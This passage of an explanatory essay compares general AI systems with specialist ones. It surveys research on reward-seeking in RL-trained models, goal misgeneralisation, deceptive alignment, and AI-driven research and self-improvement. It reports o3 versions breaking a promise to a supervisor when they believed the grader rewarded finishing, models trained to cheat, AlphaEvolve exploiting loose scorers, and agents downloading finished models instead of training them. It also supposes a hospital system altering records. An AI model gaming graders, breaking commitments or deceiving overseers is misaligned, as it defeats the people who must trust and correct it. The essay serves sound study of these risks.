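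Both habits can produce the same behaviour in training. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. In the documents for one copy, the grader liked one programming style and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If the model mostly aims to please the grader, the two copies should write noticeably different code.

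The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often suspect that such statements are a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the work, nevertheless describes a simple prompt of this kind where the model followed the grader's preference. The user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

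Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, while the models' preferences between other authorities changed little. The strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it:

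| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than any other when it believed that honesty would score well. Someone who tested it only when it held that belief would have thought that training had made it more trustworthy.

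The researchers checked the method on models whose habits they already knew. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. The copies' behaviour differed by an average of 86 percentage points for that version and 33 for the ordinary one. This suggests the method detects something real, but it doesn't establish whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

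### Would more varied training make this worse?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because it is a general strategy that scores well across many environments. But their experiment compared early and late versions from one training run, so the trend could come from the amount of training alone rather than the variety of environments.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why variety in training tasks might matter. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about the grader or relies on skills specific to that task. Training strengthens whichever approach scores better, and each approach improves with practice. Reasoning about the grader may carry over between environments, while task-specific skills mostly have to be relearned.

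As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the AI reasons about the grader in 1 percent of its attempts and succeeds 1.2 times as often when it does. If each round of training multiplies the odds of this approach by 1.2, the AI will use it in most attempts after 26 rounds. But if the AI trains in a single environment and its skills specific to that environment catch up after ten rounds, the advantage disappears when the AI is reasoning about the grader in only about 6 percent of attempts.

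If the same amount of training is divided among ten environments, the specific skills get a tenth as much practice in each and need 100 rounds to catch up. If reasoning about the grader carries over fully between environments, it becomes the more common approach after 26 rounds.

In the essay's model, the result holds only if reward-seeking scores better at first or improves faster than the specific skills, and carries over between environments at least as well as they do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help an AI do the same task when it reasons about the grader, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. A commenter noted that arithmetic carries over between environments too. Training on varied tasks may therefore favour general skills of every kind, most of them harmless.

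Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested the framework on real models. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. That hypothesis resembles what Hubinger and colleagues' formula predicts about search, because in both cases all of the training contributes to a general method, but only part of it contributes to each specific one.

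Whether reward-seeking appears seems to depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning will turn a model into a reward-seeker. It doesn't refute the o3 result, because the study was a project for a training course and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways.

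Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several aims that would lead a model to score as well as possible in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also make these aims less likely, for example through inoculation prompting, where they tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so training is less likely to reinforce a habit of working against its developers.

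The best test of the claim about variety would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, keeping total training the same, and then give each copy the opposing documents about its grader. If reward-seeking didn't increase with the number of tasks, the toy model would be wrong about something important, most likely how well this kind of reasoning carries over.

### When skill carries over and the goal doesn't

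A model can be very capable in new situations and still pursue the wrong thing. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an AI that learned to play a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still dodged obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It isn't clear that this AI searched for anything, so a model needn't be a mesa-optimiser to fail in this way.

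More varied training can help with this problem. If the coin appears in many different places, running to the right no longer scores well, and if the maze doors come in every colour, neither does heading for red things. So although variety may make inner search more likely, it can also make the search's objective more likely to be the intended one. Considering only the first effect exaggerates the danger of general systems.

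Reward-seeking is harder to remove in this way. Every new training environment has a grader, so a model that works out what each grader rewards will do well in all of them. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding environments therefore won't expose reward-seeking, as long as the graders reward the right behaviour. If a grader rewards the wrong behaviour, training pushes the model further from what its developers want.

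In the worst case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a model has an objective other than the one its developers intended and behaves well in training only to stop them from changing it. Once the model concludes that training is over, it has no reason to keep behaving well.

The consequences of learning the wrong goal depend on how general the system is. A chess network that learned to capture pieces instead of winning would lose games, and its owners would soon notice. A hospital might use a general system to shorten waiting times. If the system had learned to pursue good figures instead of prompt treatment, it could still plan, write software and negotiate with staff just as well, and the hospital would see no difference while the figures were accurate. If the system later found a way to alter the records, its skill would make the deception harder to detect.

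## Whether a general system can build the specialist it needs

A general system that plays poor chess can still win a match by using a chess engine. It could call an existing engine, write or train a new one, or improve its own training until it no longer needs one. Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement depends on the system doing the building. A chatbot's win with someone else's engine is very little evidence that it could have built one.

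### The dominance argument

Suppose the best specialist in some domain scores *S*, and a general system can use it for free. The general system could pass every question to the specialist and return the answers unchanged, which would score exactly *S*. So the best procedure available to it can't score less:

max *V*(*π*) ≥ *V*(copy) = *S*,

where *V*(*π*) is the score of procedure *π*, and the maximum covers every procedure the general system could follow. The argument works for any domain, so a general system with free access to every specialist could match or beat all of them.

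This argument is valid but nearly trivial. A ten-line program that sends chess positions to Stockfish and proteins to AlphaFold would also match both of them. The argument works in reverse as well, so neither side has to lose when each may use the other. The museum's moth classifier, for example, could do at least as well as a chatbot if it could forward pictures to the chatbot for free.

Even with free tools, the general system has to choose correctly when to rely on them. Suppose a specialist program reads 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly and a general system reads 70 correctly, including five of the ten that the specialist gets wrong. If the general system always chose the correct answer when either had one, the two together would get 95. But if it overrules the specialist and corrects four wrong diagnoses while replacing seven correct ones with wrong ones, they get 87, which is worse than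 the specialist alone.

The hospital would also pay for both systems and wait for both to finish. A general system that only passes on a specialist's answers must lose a comparison at equal cost per answer, because the specialist gives the same answers for less.

The argument becomes substantive when the specialist doesn't exist yet, because the general system has to find data, choose a design, and notice when the result is bad, and it could fail at any of these. The claim to test is that a general system can build something as good as a specialist's makers would, given roughly the same resources.

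### Using existing tools

General models can already use specialist software effectively. Claude ran existing protein-design programs and produced hundreds of working binders, and Claude Code proved far more theorems with AIProver than either did alone. Earlier, ChemCrow (2023) connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, such as programs that plan how to make a molecule. Chemists rated its answers above those of GPT-4 without tools. But when GPT-4 graded the answers, it scored the ones written without tools higher, apparently because they were fluent and looked complete.

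GPT-4's grading shows why choosing a tool can be hard. A system that knows little about a domain may not recognize that the specialist's answer is better than its own.

Researchers can estimate how much one part of a system contributes by replacing it and seeing how much the result changes. In the AIProver experiment, most of the gain remained when general Lean tools replaced the specialist. If a chatbot played chess using Stockfish and someone replaced Stockfish with a weak engine, the chatbot's rating would fall sharply, showing that the chatbot itself had contributed very little.

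### Writing and training new ones

The chess engines that coding agents wrote in 2026 were far weaker than the leading engines, but they had also been tested far less than Stockfish, which has had years of testing. The agents probably learned from published descriptions of how chess engines work, as human programmers do.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, gives better evidence that a general model can build a winning specialist. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini to change the program, including some earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. It runs and scores each new version and stores the promising ones for later prompts. After many rounds, the best program may be very different from the original.

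One task was to find faster ways to multiply grids of numbers called matrices. The school method for two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. In 2022, DeepMind trained a specialist, AlphaTensor, to find such methods. It got down to 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve rewrote a standard optimisation program into a better one, which found a method with 48 multiplications that also works for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes.

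So a general model had built a program that beat a specialist in its own domain. But people had chosen the problem, written the scoring program and designed the loop. AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate and that measures what people intend. Later in 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched many of the best known results and improved some, but it was also very good at exploiting loose scoring programs, such as ones that tolerated small rounding errors.

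When the specialist is a neural network, the general system has to train it rather than write it directly. Human researchers directed the work when OpenAI turned a general model into GPT-4b micro, a protein specialist. PostTrainBench, a benchmark from early 2026, tested whether coding agents could do this kind of work. Each agent had ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI processor, to turn a small, raw language model into a useful one. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent across the tests, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions the models' own makers had trained.

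The agents did better when the target was narrow. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to call software functions in the right format. The trained model scored 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version, which has to do many other things as well. Some agents cheated by downloading a finished model instead of training one. That would be sensible if the goal were only to get a good model, but a test of whether agents can build one has to limit which existing models they can use.

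### Choosing the experiments

Training a good specialist usually takes many experiments, and someone has to choose them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well general models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, including selecting training data, fine-tuning models and predicting people's preferences. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each problem, worked with the same agent and the same limits. The best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard for comparison.

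The main measure compares how much computing the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of processor time and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including the expert's salary.

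Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months. A model can reach the expert's score in half the time and then find little else to improve. The multiplier matters more for building an adequate specialist cheaply, and the final score matters more for beating the best specialist in the world.

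Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. The result therefore doesn't show that the models are less original than people, but it does suggest that the tasks reward skilful use of known methods.

The experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

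TasteVal is good evidence that a general model can direct the building of small specialists as well as a human expert can. The low price may matter as much as the skill. A museum might not pay $9,000 for an expert to improve its moth classifier, but it might well pay $282. General systems could then lead in many small domains because nobody had thought it worth building a specialist there before.

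TasteVal doesn't show that general models are the best builders, because it included no AI system designed only for research. Such a system might need even less computing.

### Improving its own training

AlphaEvolve has also improved itself, though modestly, by speeding up the training of Gemini, the model it uses. It found a way to run one important calculation 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

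By late 2026 general models were doing much more of the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that public models are quickly getting better at such work. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original tests. The new tests include much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

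The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

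METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing. Outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

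OpenAI has published more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The October success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

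If success keeps falling with task length at the rate in the table, OpenAI's agents would complete half of the tasks that are a little over two hours long. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. Extrapolating METR's trend to September 1 gives the best models an 80 percent success rate on tasks 26.7 hours long. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length that OpenAI's internal data imply, which would be about 12 minutes.

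An 80 percent standard may make the agents look weaker than they are, because some real tasks are impossible. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would fail the standard at every task length. The comparison is still a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to everyday research, where people give unclear instructions and code has to fit into large existing systems.

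People also still direct the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human researchers still set priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. A general model that improves its successor under these conditions still does only part of the work of self-improvement.

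### Work that a computer can't score

AlphaEvolve, PostTrainBench and most of METR's tasks use a score that a computer can calculate. But much of the skill in building a specialist lies in deciding what to build and what to measure, and models have done worse at this. Newsroom America reports that METR's latest tests asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

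Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of AI research measure the kind of task where models do best. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

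Choosing a research question seems harder for models than designing a study to answer it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. It had models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose new work, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions people took but fell far behind on the concrete approaches. This comparison may partly measure how well models predict fashion, since a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would earn no credit. Expert judgment is an imperfect standard too. Anthropic built a test from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences within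 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time.

These studies show a gap, but it's less clear whether it is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the model how its work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Hiding the scoring method reduced both multipliers by a similar proportion, and Opus 5.0 remained about nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5. The numbers are very uncertain with only four tasks, but they give no indication that progress on scored tasks disappears when the scoring method is hidden. Both models built their own tests in response, and Opus 5.0's were better.

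If the gap stays large, general systems should be good at improving specialists in domains like chess, where success is clear, and much worse at building one to improve a school or judge a scientific theory. A person could supply the measure of success, but the system would then be building a specialist that someone else had defined.

### Laboratories and data

Some specialists depend on facts that nobody can get by computing. Suppose a project to build a new protein-design system takes 100 weeks, 40 for programming and analysis and 60 for laboratory work. An AI that did the programming and analysis ten times as fast would cut the project to 64 weeks. An AI that did them instantly would save only four more weeks.

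In 2000, the public database of protein structures held less than a tenth of the number AlphaFold later learned from. Even a brilliant AI system doing research then couldn't have calculated the missing measurements from nothing, though it might have designed a network that needed fewer examples or found better uses for protein sequences.

A better researcher can reduce laboratory work by choosing more informative experiments. TasteVal measures much the same skill, but most of its submissions take less than ten minutes to score, whereas a laboratory may need weeks to test a protein. At that pace, a model that learns by trying many things would lose much of its advantage over a careful person who tries only a few.

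### Specialists improve too

A general system's discoveries about AI can also improve specialist systems. A faster way to multiply matrices speeds up training for both Gemini and a protein specialist. If a new method let every neural network learn from half as much data, both kinds of system would improve, and the specialist might keep its lead.

The Stockfish team could also ask a general system to improve its engine. If that worked, the specialist would be harder to beat. The general system could match the new engine by using it, as the dominance argument predicts, but it would be no better at chess on its own. It could overtake specialists unaided only if AI research improved general training faster than specialised training. None of these experiments measures that difference.

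The makers of specialists can only use discoveries they know about. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a company's general models made large advances in secret, the company could use those advances to train better general systems and better specialists than anyone else had. An independent chess or protein team might then fall behind the company's own specialists, even if focused training still worked best.
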